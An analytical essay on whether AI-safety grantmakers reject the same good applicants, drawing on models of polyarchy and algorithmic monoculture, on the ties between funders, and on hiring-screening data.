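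*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that when hiring managers chose interviewees themselves, managers at different companies often agreed with each other. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares how often every employer rejected an applicant with how often that would happen if employers decided independently. A rate above that baseline shows that decisions are correlated, but showing that errors are correlated also requires knowing how many of the rejected applicants were good.

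It is hard to find out whether funders were wrong to reject a research proposal, because most rejected projects never happen. Experts could grade the rejected proposals afterwards, but experts who share the funders' beliefs will judge the shared mistakes to be correct decisions, so the measured error correlation will be too low.

Crude grading has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the good applicants are easy to recognise, so each funder accepts 90% of them, and the other half are hard, so each funder accepts 30%. The funders judge each case independently. Each accepts 60% of good applicants overall, but anyone who lumps the easy and hard cases together will measure an error correlation of 0.375. This correlation arises because some good applicants are harder to recognise than others, not because the funders share a bias or an adviser.

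### A shared blind spot

The same correlation of 0.375 can arise from something much worse. Suppose that all funders with a given worldview reject a fifth of good applicants, perhaps because they think that whole line of research is pointless. They accept each of the remaining good applicants with probability 0.75, independently of one another. Each funder again accepts 60% of good applicants overall (0.8 × 0.75), so its own record looks no different. With n such funders, the share of good applicants whom they all reject is

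0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ

The table compares this with fully independent errors and with the mixture of easy and hard cases.

| Number of funders | Missed, independent errors | Missed, easy and hard cases | Missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 20.0% |

With two funders, the last two columns are identical, so no amount of data on pairs of funders could distinguish them. With ten, nearly all the hard cases have found a funder, but the applicants in the blind spot are still unfunded. It makes sense for a hard case to keep applying, whereas an applicant in the blind spot wastes time on each application to a like-minded funder and can't tell this from the rejections.

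If the like-minded funders err independently about bad projects, two of them produce a value of 0.462 per applicant, slightly more than one does. Adding a third lowers the value to 0.397, because that funder finds less than one more good project per hundred applicants but makes about ten more bad grants.

Suppose the first funder is joined by one with a different worldview, whose errors are independent of the first one's. The second funder is worse at recognising good work and accepts only half of all good applicants, whichever side of the blind spot they are on. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of good applicants. Like-minded funders could approach that level but never reach it, however many there were.

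A newcomer's overall acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on how many of the good applicants rejected by existing funders it accepts. In the example, a second like-minded funder accepts 37.5% of these applicants and a third accepts 15%. A funder with independent errors accepts 50% whether it arrives second or tenth. If it joined two like-minded funders, it would cut the misses from 25% to 12.5%.

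A funder could do better still by looking for what the others neglect. If it accepted every good applicant in the blind spot and 37.5% of good applicants elsewhere, it would again accept half of all good applicants, but it and the first funder would both reject only 12.5%. Their errors would be negatively correlated. Research on voting has a similar result. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed in 1992 that negative dependence between groups of voters can make a majority more accurate even if some voters are poorly informed.

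To be worth adding, a new funder also has to reject enough bad projects. A funder that decided by coin toss would make errors independent of everyone else's, and it too would accept half of all good applicants. But it would also accept half of the bad ones, and adding it to the first funder would lower the value from 0.44 to 0.32. The new funder in the example improves on having one funder only if it accepts fewer than about 31% of bad projects. The argument therefore favours a different funder over another similar one even if the different funder's judgment is somewhat worse, but not if it is much worse.

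How much this matters depends on whether funders have strict blind spots. A funder that thinks an approach is pointless may still fund an exceptional person working on it. Li and Hai's model has no strict blind spots, because every project has some chance of passing any given screen. A large enough polyarchy therefore eventually accepts everything, good and bad. If like-minded funders each independently accepted even 10% of the good applicants in the supposed blind spot, ten funders would together accept about two thirds of those applicants, but they would also fund most of the bad projects.

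### Juries and committees

Most theory on correlated judgments concerns majority votes. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of error falls toward zero as the group grows. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons votes may be correlated, and notes that adding voters helps little if the correlation is high.

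Li and Hai work out how much error remains. If each member is right with probability p and the members' underlying scores have correlation ρ, an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put in p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, and the infinite committee still rejects 36% of good projects, compared with 40% for one person.

The loss can be expressed more simply as the number of independent votes a panel is worth, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates this for nine AI models that judged items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if the judges were independent. At that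 correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

A low correlation between pairs of voters can also make a panel look safer than it is. In one standard model, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability q and otherwise votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) converts models of this kind into ordinary correlation coefficients. When the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two voters is q². If voters who are right 60% of the time each follow the leader on one question in five, the correlation is only 0.04. But when the leader is wrong, about 48% of the voters are right (0.8 × 0.6), so the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong too. A panel of thousands is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

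Separate funders cope with an opinion leader much better than a majority vote does, because a good applicant needs only one of them to say yes. With five funders in place of the voters, the same leader raises the share of good applicants rejected by all five from 1.0% to 1.7%. A moderately influential adviser could therefore ruin a large committee's decisions but do little harm to funders who decide separately. If the funders follow the adviser nearly all the time, deciding separately stops helping.

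Correlation may not be the first thing to fix on a panel. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code, and tested ways of choosing how many approvals to require. Majority voting produced a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number based on how serious wrong approvals and wrong rejections are, while assuming independent votes, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking correlation into account as well reduced it only to 50.77. Repeated votes from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 in the underlying scores, compared with about 0.6 for different models, so asking one model three times gained almost nothing.

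### A better adviser whom everyone follows

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that the overall result can be worse when every funder uses the same source of advice, even if that source is more accurate than any funder's own judgment.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and the second firm cannot hire the first firm's choice. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. Under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own rankings.

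One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm choosing second therefore benefits from using its own ranking, which might give it a different first choice, because the shared ranking usually leaves it with the runner-up. The other condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it chose less accurately, because better candidates remain.

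The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between using it too and relying on its own ranking. Because an independent opinion has value, this algorithm must be more accurate than the firm's own ranking. When both firms use it, each does as well as it would by using its own ranking against a rival with the algorithm. But each would do better still if its rival also used its own, less accurate ranking, so both firms would gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but the overall result is still worse than if neither did.

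Something similar can happen to funders in the running example. Suppose an adviser is more accurate than either funder, accepting 65% of good projects and 15% of bad ones, while each funder accepts 60% and 20%. The adviser's errors are independent of the funders'. Applicants apply to one funder at random and try the other if the first rejects them. The results below show the value each funder gets per applicant in the pool if it counts only the grants it makes itself.

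| This funder | Other funder uses own judgment | Other funder follows adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Uses own judgment | 0.276 | 0.257 |
| Follows adviser | 0.347 | 0.265 |

Each funder does better by following the adviser, whatever the other does. So both follow, and each gets 0.265 instead of the 0.276 it would have had if both had used their own judgment. The field's total is 0.53 instead of 0.552. The total would be highest, at 0.604, if one funder followed the adviser and the other didn't.

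Philanthropic funders can avoid this loss in a way that Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms cannot, because funders are supposed to care about the total rather than their own scores. A funder who knew that the other was already following the adviser would not do the same, since that would lower the total from 0.604 to 0.53. This requires the funder to know whose advice the other takes and to accept a worse-looking record for the sake of the field.

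The loss is small in the example and in most of the cases that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, they find a case where the shared algorithm makes the outcome about 4% worse. In an example with three firms, each firm's result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. In one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with the same ranking as its competitor than with an equally accurate one of its own. Their theorem shows that a more accurate shared evaluation *can* be worse for everyone, but not that the loss is likely to be large or to occur every time funders share an adviser. If the adviser were much more accurate than the funders, both funders should follow the adviser.

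### When the number of grants is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared evaluator is less dangerous than many people suppose. Their most important objection is that using different evaluators reduces the number of people left out only if there are more places to fill. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether or not the employers agree on whom to hire.

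In the running example, two independent funders make 45.6 grants per hundred applicants and one funder makes 28, so part of the benefit of adding a second funder comes from spending more money. To isolate the benefit of independent judgment, suppose that each funder scores applicants with normally distributed errors and funds those above a bar. If two independent funders had money for only 28 grants between them, they would have to raise their bars until each accepted about 42% of good applicants and just under 10% of bad ones. Together they would fund 13.2 good projects, compared with 12 for a single funder making 28 grants. Independent judgment would therefore add 1.2 good projects, much less than the 4.8 in the original comparison.

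Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single evaluator can do better than many separate ones if it combines all their judgments. The two funders in the example would do better this way too. If they averaged their scores for every applicant and funded the top 28, 14.5 of the grants would go to good projects. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 job candidates gave the same ranking, with averaging the firms' estimates first, separate judgments close behind, and one shared estimate last. So the problem with a single decision-maker is that it usually has only one opinion to go on. But averaging helps only while the opinions are independent, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that collecting them all in one place is practical.

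Averaging can also hide an opinion that only one evaluator holds, which may be the one that matters when everyone else has a blind spot. The opposite policy, trusting the most enthusiastic evaluator, is vulnerable to overestimates. Hedden and Raghavan describe models by Peng and Garg in which applicants succeed based on their highest score from any evaluator. As the number of independent evaluators grows, this policy selects the best applicants almost perfectly if very large errors are rare enough, but becomes no better than choosing at random if large overestimates are common.

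Hedden and Raghavan think the most convincing objection to a shared evaluator is that it can hinder learning. An evaluator sees results only from the options it tries, so if the first few attempts at a good option go badly by chance, people who share all their information will drop it and never discover the mistake. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated choices between two options, separate groups that each learned only from their own results identified the better option more reliably than one group that shared everything. If all research funders relied on the same track record, two or three disappointing grants could end support for a promising line of work everywhere. A funder that hadn't seen those results might fund the work and find out that it was good.

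## Why alignment funders may reject the same people

Nobody has published an error correlation for alignment funders, so the argument that they make the same mistakes relies on evidence of shared influences on their decisions. Funders may start from the same beliefs, spend the same donor's money, trust the same advisers, or rely on the same staff and software. Applicants may also tailor their proposals to the largest funder's preferences, even when applying to others. Any of these could raise the correlation, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

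### Shared beliefs and a common recruiting pool

Two grantmakers who have never met can reject the same project because they share a worldview. If both think the main danger is an AI system that deceives its makers, neither will see much point in research on other dangers. Funders are more likely to think alike if they recruit from the same communities. Many alignment grantmakers come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, or from the rationalist community, which formed around online writing about reasoning and AI.

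Some funders share evaluators or draw them from the same organisation. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) names seven evaluators confirmed for that platform's first round. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the six evaluators in the main track of its 2025 round included Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive.

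People who disagree in public may also have similar beliefs about the risk. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had suggested that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology.

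But people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which research would help. Muehlhauser reports that Coefficient's AI staff disagree a lot about which grants are good enough to recommend. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also disagreed about which alignment agendas were promising, according to its parent's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Disagreement inside a funder limits how closely its decisions can correlate with those of other funders. If an applicant's chances depend heavily on which staff member reviews the application, another funder can't consistently reach the same verdict.

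The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also changes its panels. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three main-track evaluators, none of whom is among the four named for 2025. Some evaluators in each year were anonymous, so the panels may have overlapped, but an applicant whom the 2024 panel misjudged probably had mostly new evaluators a year later. SFF has also run separate fairness and freedom tracks, with evaluators from outside the usual alignment circles.

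The most direct claim of correlated errors is in Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), which warns new donors about bureaucratic, conservative regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". Mowshowitz has judged four SFF rounds, so his opinion is informed, but he gives no examples. The post also promotes a platform that will pay him a percentage of the grants he recommends.

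Funders' networks can also lead them to reject the same people, even if their beliefs differ. A former grantmaker who helped give away about $700 million at Google.org has argued that funders in a hurry choose people they can check quickly, often through an introduction from someone they trust. He presents this as a hypothesis and has no controlled test of it. If he is right, two alignment funders with opposite theories of AI risk could both pass over a good mathematician because nobody in either network had heard of the person.

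### Money from the same donor

Funders with separate names, application forms and staff can still depend on one donor. The clearest case is EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, before it began to separate from Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) in 2023. According to the *EA Funds organisational update*, Coefficient had been paying all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the grant budgets for the LTFF and a sister fund. The chairs of both funds also worked at Coefficient. Their supervisor there sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh.

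A fund in that position has reasons to avoid grants its backer would dislike, even if nobody tells it to. Parikh hoped that separation would make EA Funds feel less beholden to Coefficient and free it to support work that Coefficient thought less promising. Under the plan, both chairs would step down, and Coefficient would replace its fixed grant with $2 for every $1 from other donors, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. Its contribution would then depend on whether other people thought the funds were good. The LTFF reached its limit by late December 2023, when the sister fund had drawn only $1.3 million. According to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Coefficient was later paying for EA Funds' operations but not for its grants.

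The people running Coefficient and the LTFF thought the ties between the two organisations were close enough to be worth cutting, but this doesn't show that both rejected the same good applicants.

A donor's exclusions can limit a grantmaker more directly. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, works through Coefficient. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the foundation has no staff of its own. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default not to enter new ones. It declined to fund research that Coefficient's staff had wanted to explore on whether digital minds could have moral status. Grantees and other observers said it was also ending its funding for work on wild animals and invertebrates. Neither organisation published a full list of the excluded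 areas.

Moskovitz wrote that he generally thought the areas were valuable, but that each one also used up attention, energy and political influence, which he had less of than money. He worried, for instance, that work on digital minds would make people think concern about AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. An applicant can't overcome this kind of rejection with a better proposal, because the objection isn't to its quality.

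Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons and has long criticised Coefficient, thinks the effect spread well beyond the named areas. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that projects came to need an *obviously* low reputational risk, and that Coefficient's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode one-sided. If Habryka is right, the people most affected would be those whose work takes a long time to explain, which might include some of the more original alignment researchers.

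Giving through an intermediary wouldn't necessarily remove a donor's exclusions. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent regranting organisation, but Coefficient's staff persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants. This had already happened to him in San Francisco, where people associated him with a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the attorney.

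The exclusions probably matter less for alignment research than the argument over them suggests. None of the examples above is technical alignment work, and Moskovitz said he wanted to focus more on AI safety. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

Coefficient can also take projects that Good Ventures won't fund to other donors. It reported in its 2025 letter that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than double the previous year's amount. This makes other donors' decisions depend less on Good Ventures' exclusions, but more on the judgment of Coefficient's staff. If the staff underrate a project, they are unlikely to recommend it to any of the donors they advise.

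Funders with different donors may still avoid the same grants to protect a shared reputation. Moskovitz complained that a second big foundation in the field, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had not protected him when FTX collapsed. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes similar caution at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants the fund's managers were most excited about created legal risks or threatened the reputation of effective altruism, and Parikh began to limit what he would consider.

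The details of these limits vary by funder, though. The LTFF's difficult cases included grants to individuals and to companies. According to Habryka in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, SFF permanently bars anyone who appears to advocate violence, even through a fictional character's joke. Few applicants are likely to be affected by both funders' limits.

### Deference and shared references

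In 2025, Abraham Rowe, who has worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism, argued that people in the movement defer to funders far more than people in other charitable fields do. He described an organisation that changed its strategy after at most three sentences of feedback from a funder. Twice, leaders told him they had moved a long way towards a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it.

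Funders' errors become correlated when one grantmaker defers to another. Rowe gives one example, in which a major grantmaker relied mainly on another funder's opinions for its evaluations, and the programmes it supported achieved nothing, for reasons insiders had seen in advance. Rowe withheld the names, described his argument as very low-confidence, and drew much of it from animal welfare. There is some reason to think that grantmakers copy each other, but little evidence of how often alignment funders do.

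Rowe also thinks that funders are all missing the same information. Charities have little reason to tell funders about failures or to criticise one another. Staff at many animal charities knew about pervasive sexual harassment by certain people for years before the major funders did. A gap like this would correlate funders' errors about bad applicants, but it wouldn't explain why several funders reject the same good one.

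People who replied to Rowe disagreed about the cause. Some thought the funders' power explained more than respect for their judgment did, since an organisation that gets a third or half of its income from a few funders can't easily ignore them. One of them said an organisation may follow a funder's wishes to survive and then come to believe the funder was right. Anyone who later defers to both the funder and the apparent consensus among its grantees counts the funder's opinion twice. A new alignment funder who asked five heads of organisations about an applicant could therefore hear Coefficient's opinion five times.

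The head of one organisation funded mostly from outside EA found Rowe's stories bizarre and could hardly imagine deferring to a funder. They said that in the wider charity world, organisations that reshape themselves to get money are often weak. Another reply pointed out that having more funders helps only if the new ones aren't worse.

One large funder, SFF, seems to have less information in common with the others than it might. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by one of SFF's evaluators that year, complains that by default they don't see what professional grantmakers know about applicants. This probably makes SFF's evaluators less accurate, but it also means they don't automatically adopt the professionals' mistakes.

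### People who serve several funds

The same person may assess an applicant at more than one fund. Parikh led the LTFF, manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. *Closing the LTFF* says he will also advise the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka has worked on grants for the LTFF, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and SFF, and is an evaluator on his own platform. Mowshowitz and Soares have evaluated for both SFF and Lightcone Commons.

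The LTFF's closure strengthened some of these links. Its managers were to oversee spending of up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The platform also imported most of the LTFF's applications, with the applicants' permission. The same managers could therefore review some of the same applicants again.

The effect of sharing one grantmaker depends on how the funds divide the work. Suppose two funds each have five grantmakers, one of whom works at both, and each fund assigns every application to one of its grantmakers at random. The shared grantmaker then handles the same applicant at both funds one time in 25. If the funds' decisions are otherwise independent, the error correlation is 0.04, and the share of good applicants whom both funds reject rises from 16% to 17% in the running example.

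Now suppose that the shared grantmaker specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and handles every interpretability application at both funds. The two funds would then reject the same interpretability researchers, including 40% of the good ones. In other fields, both funds would still reject 16% of the good applicants. Alignment has many narrow specialisms and few people who can judge them, so this second arrangement may be closer to what happens in practice.

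The same person won't always make the same decision at different funders, however. Parikh considered fewer unusual grants at the LTFF because of the legal and reputational limits of its host. Lightcone Commons can handle grants to individuals, companies and foreign organisations, and gives no evaluator or donor a veto over anyone else's grants. An LTFF manager could support a project there that the LTFF would have found too difficult to fund.

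### Shared AI tools

AI tools can make several evaluators overlook the same thing. If an AI-written summary leaves out the paragraph explaining why a strange idea might work, nobody who relies on the summary will see that explanation. Evaluators who use different language models may still miss the same things, since different models often make the same errors.

SFF's evaluators have little time to read the original applications. For 2026, the fund suggested spending 30 hours on about 200 applications, or nine minutes each. One task gave evaluators an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that evaluators read no application in full, and says they often worked from AI summaries. SFF's staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and divided the closer investigations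 among themselves.

AI also helped with the evaluators' own writing. In a comment on *Lightcone Commons*, one of SFF's staff says that the 2026 process used AI in roughly five to ten ways. One tool checked evaluators' notes for seven features that had made earlier notes useful. Its suggestions were optional, but at least one evaluator seems to have thought they were required. Such a checklist could lead evaluators to ask the same questions about every project, even when those are the wrong questions.

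Lightcone Commons also offers its evaluators AI tools, but without a set rubric. A screening team reads and tags every application before the evaluators see it.

This is evidence that funders use AI, but not that AI has caused any good applicant to be rejected. Summaries could even reduce false negatives if evaluators would otherwise spend only 20 seconds on the original. They are also more likely to correlate judgments within a fund than between funds, unless the funds buy the same tools or share the summaries.

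### Applicants who propose what the main funder wants

So far we have treated the pool of projects as fixed, but researchers can see what gets funded and change their proposals to match. If they all drop the same idea, no funder will reject it, so it won't appear in any record of false negatives.

Sah and Stiglitz look at a related question, which is whether a polyarchy or a hierarchy encourages inventors to produce more good projects. In their model, an inventor gets a benefit Ua from an accepted project and a smaller benefit Ur from a rejected one. The inventor can produce more good projects only by producing fewer bad ones. Let

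U = Ur / (Ua − Ur)

be the benefit of having produced a project at all, relative to the bonus for acceptance. If the system as a whole accepts good projects with probability f1 and bad ones with probability f2, a good project is worth

(f1 + U) / (f2 + U)

times as much to the inventor as a bad one. The larger this ratio is, the more good projects the inventor produces. Sah and Stiglitz show that it is larger in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy only if p1 + p2 is less than 1 and

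U > p1p2 / (1 − p1 − p2)

In the running example, where p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.2, the threshold is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. A rejected project must therefore be worth more than 37.5% as much to its inventor as an accepted one. The same threshold applies when comparing two funders with one, though Sah and Stiglitz don't discuss this.

| Value of U | One funder | Polyarchy of two | Hierarchy of two |
|---|---|---|---|
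| 0 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 9.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.16 |

If a rejected project is worth nothing to the applicant (U = 0), a second funder weakens the incentive to produce good work, because bad projects get a second chance too. This might describe someone who needs a grant to pay the rent. An academic who can publish the idea anyway may be above the threshold where a second funder strengthens the incentive, but the benefit is then tiny. If errors are equally correlated for good and bad projects, the correlation shrinks the effect in either direction but doesn't move the threshold. The result therefore gives little support to the hope that more funders would draw out better proposals.

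But Sah and Stiglitz's inventors choose only between good and bad projects, not between a topic the main funder likes and one it dislikes. Suppose the main funder accepts 75% of good projects on a popular topic and none on a neglected one, while a newcomer with a different worldview independently accepts half of the good projects on either. With only the main funder, a researcher who needs money has to choose the popular topic. With both, a good project has an 87.5% chance of funding on the popular topic and 50% on the neglected one. A researcher who gets nothing from a rejected project will then choose the neglected topic only if they value funded work on it at least 1.75 times as much as funded work on the popular one. The newcomer makes it possible to get funding for the neglected topic, but most applicants would still do better by choosing the popular one.

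A dispute between Muehlhauser and Habryka around the end of 2024 shows how hard it is to detect this effect. Good Ventures had told Coefficient that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Habryka argued that this discouraged people from starting groups to do this work. Muehlhauser replied that other donors had millions of dollars available for it, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few opportunities good enough to recommend. Habryka thought that Coefficient's own choices had left it out of touch with the people who could do the work.

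Both could be right, because good proposals would be scarce either if the work were unpromising or if potential founders had given up in advance. The dispute was about policy, but the same problem arises with alignment topics that attract very few applicants.

Coefficient's growing preference for headhunting could add to the problem. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* observes that early-stage funders often decide which projects are needed before they search for a founder. This gives ambitious people a reason to learn the funder's view, which is harmless if the view is correct and may even save them from wasting years on a bad idea.

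### Rejections without a shared judgment

Several funders can reject the same person without any of them thinking the project is bad. According to the new fund's announcement, many institutional funders don't make grants as small as $25,000, so an applicant who needs that much could be rejected everywhere because of the size of the request. SFF takes five months after its deadline to make decisions and runs one main round a year, although it approved over $8 million in faster grants in April and May 2026. Habryka warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible.

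A shortage of staff time can also lead funders to reject the same people. SFF had about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. If other funders had similar surges, they would all reject more good applicants, but mostly different ones. Suppose two funders each have no time to read 30% of their applications. If each skips applications at random, both will leave the same 9% of applicants unread. If both skip the smallest requests, the figure could be as high as 30%.

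This second case would look just like a shared blind spot in a table of decisions, but it needs a different remedy. A like-minded funder with spare staff and a willingness to make small grants would solve it, whereas a funder with an unusual worldview but the same minimum grant size would not.

### Signs that funders judge independently

Coefficient has repeatedly said it wants others to disagree with it. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it asked them to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", and welcomed the independent advice that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund give donors. In 2024 its chief executive called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. Moskovitz offered to leave Coefficient's board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less.

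Habryka is sceptical, because Coefficient had refused to fund his earlier attempts to attract more donors and, he says, discouraged him from making them. Another commenter thought the refusal was reasonable, since Jaan Tallinn was already paying for the grants and Coefficient's money would have made the programmes less independent. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of its rounds totalled $21.29 million, including $9.62 million that Tallinn gave on the recommendation of Lightspeed Grants, one of the programmes Coefficient had declined to support. One funder therefore supported what another had turned down, though the project was a grantmaker and not a piece of research.

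Some funders also look for projects that others won't support. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it funds fully and support good projects that it can't. Donors who do this deliberately would make funders' errors less correlated. But the post criticises SFF's evaluators for paying too little attention to what Good Ventures will fund, so SFF seems to do this less than it could.

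Public disagreement doesn't seem to stop people from getting funded. In 2024, Habryka told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Coefficient and Good Ventures were quite bad for the world. Two years later, Moskovitz was listed as a donor to Habryka's new platform, for about $5 million in its first round and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. But Habryka was already well known to Moskovitz, and an unknown researcher whom Coefficient had turned down would have found it much harder to get reconsidered.

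## How often separate evaluators reject the same applicant

Shared beliefs, donors and advisers could make funders reject the same people, but checking whether this happens requires data on the funders' decisions. Without such data for alignment funders, the best evidence comes from employers, language models, and the panels that review grant applications and papers.

### One vendor's hiring models

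The largest comparison uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other companies. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 42% of applications get no recommendation. The employer makes the final decision, but a typical position attracts about 2,400 applications, so the employer is unlikely to consider many people who weren't recommended. Bommasani and colleagues therefore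 count those people as rejected.

Forty-two of the models served more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers that shared a model got the same score from both, but few people did. More often, an applicant's evaluations were linked because pymetrics keeps game results for 330 days and reuses them, so one poor performance carried over to every application made in that period.

Bommasani and colleagues use each position's rejection rate to calculate how often systemic rejection (rejection by everyone a person applied to) would happen if the models judged independently. If someone applies for three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants, the chance of three rejections is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. This is also how often all three positions would reject if each had a different, randomly chosen applicant. The independence baseline is the average of this chance over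 everyone who made three applications.

The actual rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. (The paper's baseline uses each position's own rate, so it differs somewhat from this rough calculation.)

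Most applicants applied only once, so the 4% figure is based on just the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because 35,712 people made that many. People who keep applying may also differ from other applicants, because someone who gets a job after the second application usually stops.

Bommasani and colleagues then asked whether the unlucky applicants would have done better elsewhere. At their request, pymetrics ran 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced, which left an average of 145 models per person. When the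 researchers drew models at random from these sets, the systemic rejection rate first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Correlated screening therefore forced people to apply two and a half times as often, but it didn't exclude anyone completely. These applicants were hard cases, not in a shared blind spot. The number 25 shouldn't be applied to grants, though, because the pymetrics models recommend more than half of applicants and alignment funders accept far fewer.

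Pooling the decisions can also hide a pattern that affects one group. Under US guidelines, a hiring process may need investigation if it selects a group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Across all of pymetrics's applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, well above that threshold. But 10.6% of individual positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions drew about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. A fund could likewise have a normal overall acceptance rate and still reject nearly everyone who works on one topic.

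### The comparison with 108 large firms

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether ordinary hiring also produces this much systemic rejection, using an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. The economists sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US firms between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which résumés got a callback. Some of the firms used screening software, probably from different vendors, and others didn't.

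| Number of applications | No call back, observed | No call back, expected under independence | Invented applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 58% | 3,105 |
| 3 | 42% | 44% | 1,070 |
| 4 | 29% | 33% | 318 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% | 124 |
| 15 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 375 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 218 |

The rates are close to what independent decisions would produce, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

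The comparison can't show whether firms misjudge the same real applicants. The experiment generally didn't send an identical résumé to several firms, so Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as the same applicant if they matched on name, race, gender, whether the person was over 40, and a few other details such as club memberships. The economists wanted to measure the effects of these details, and had chosen everything else to make the résumés equally appealing. The applicants therefore differed so little in quality that even employers with identical standards would have had little to agree about. The result still suggests that the firms didn't share strong reactions to the details that varied.

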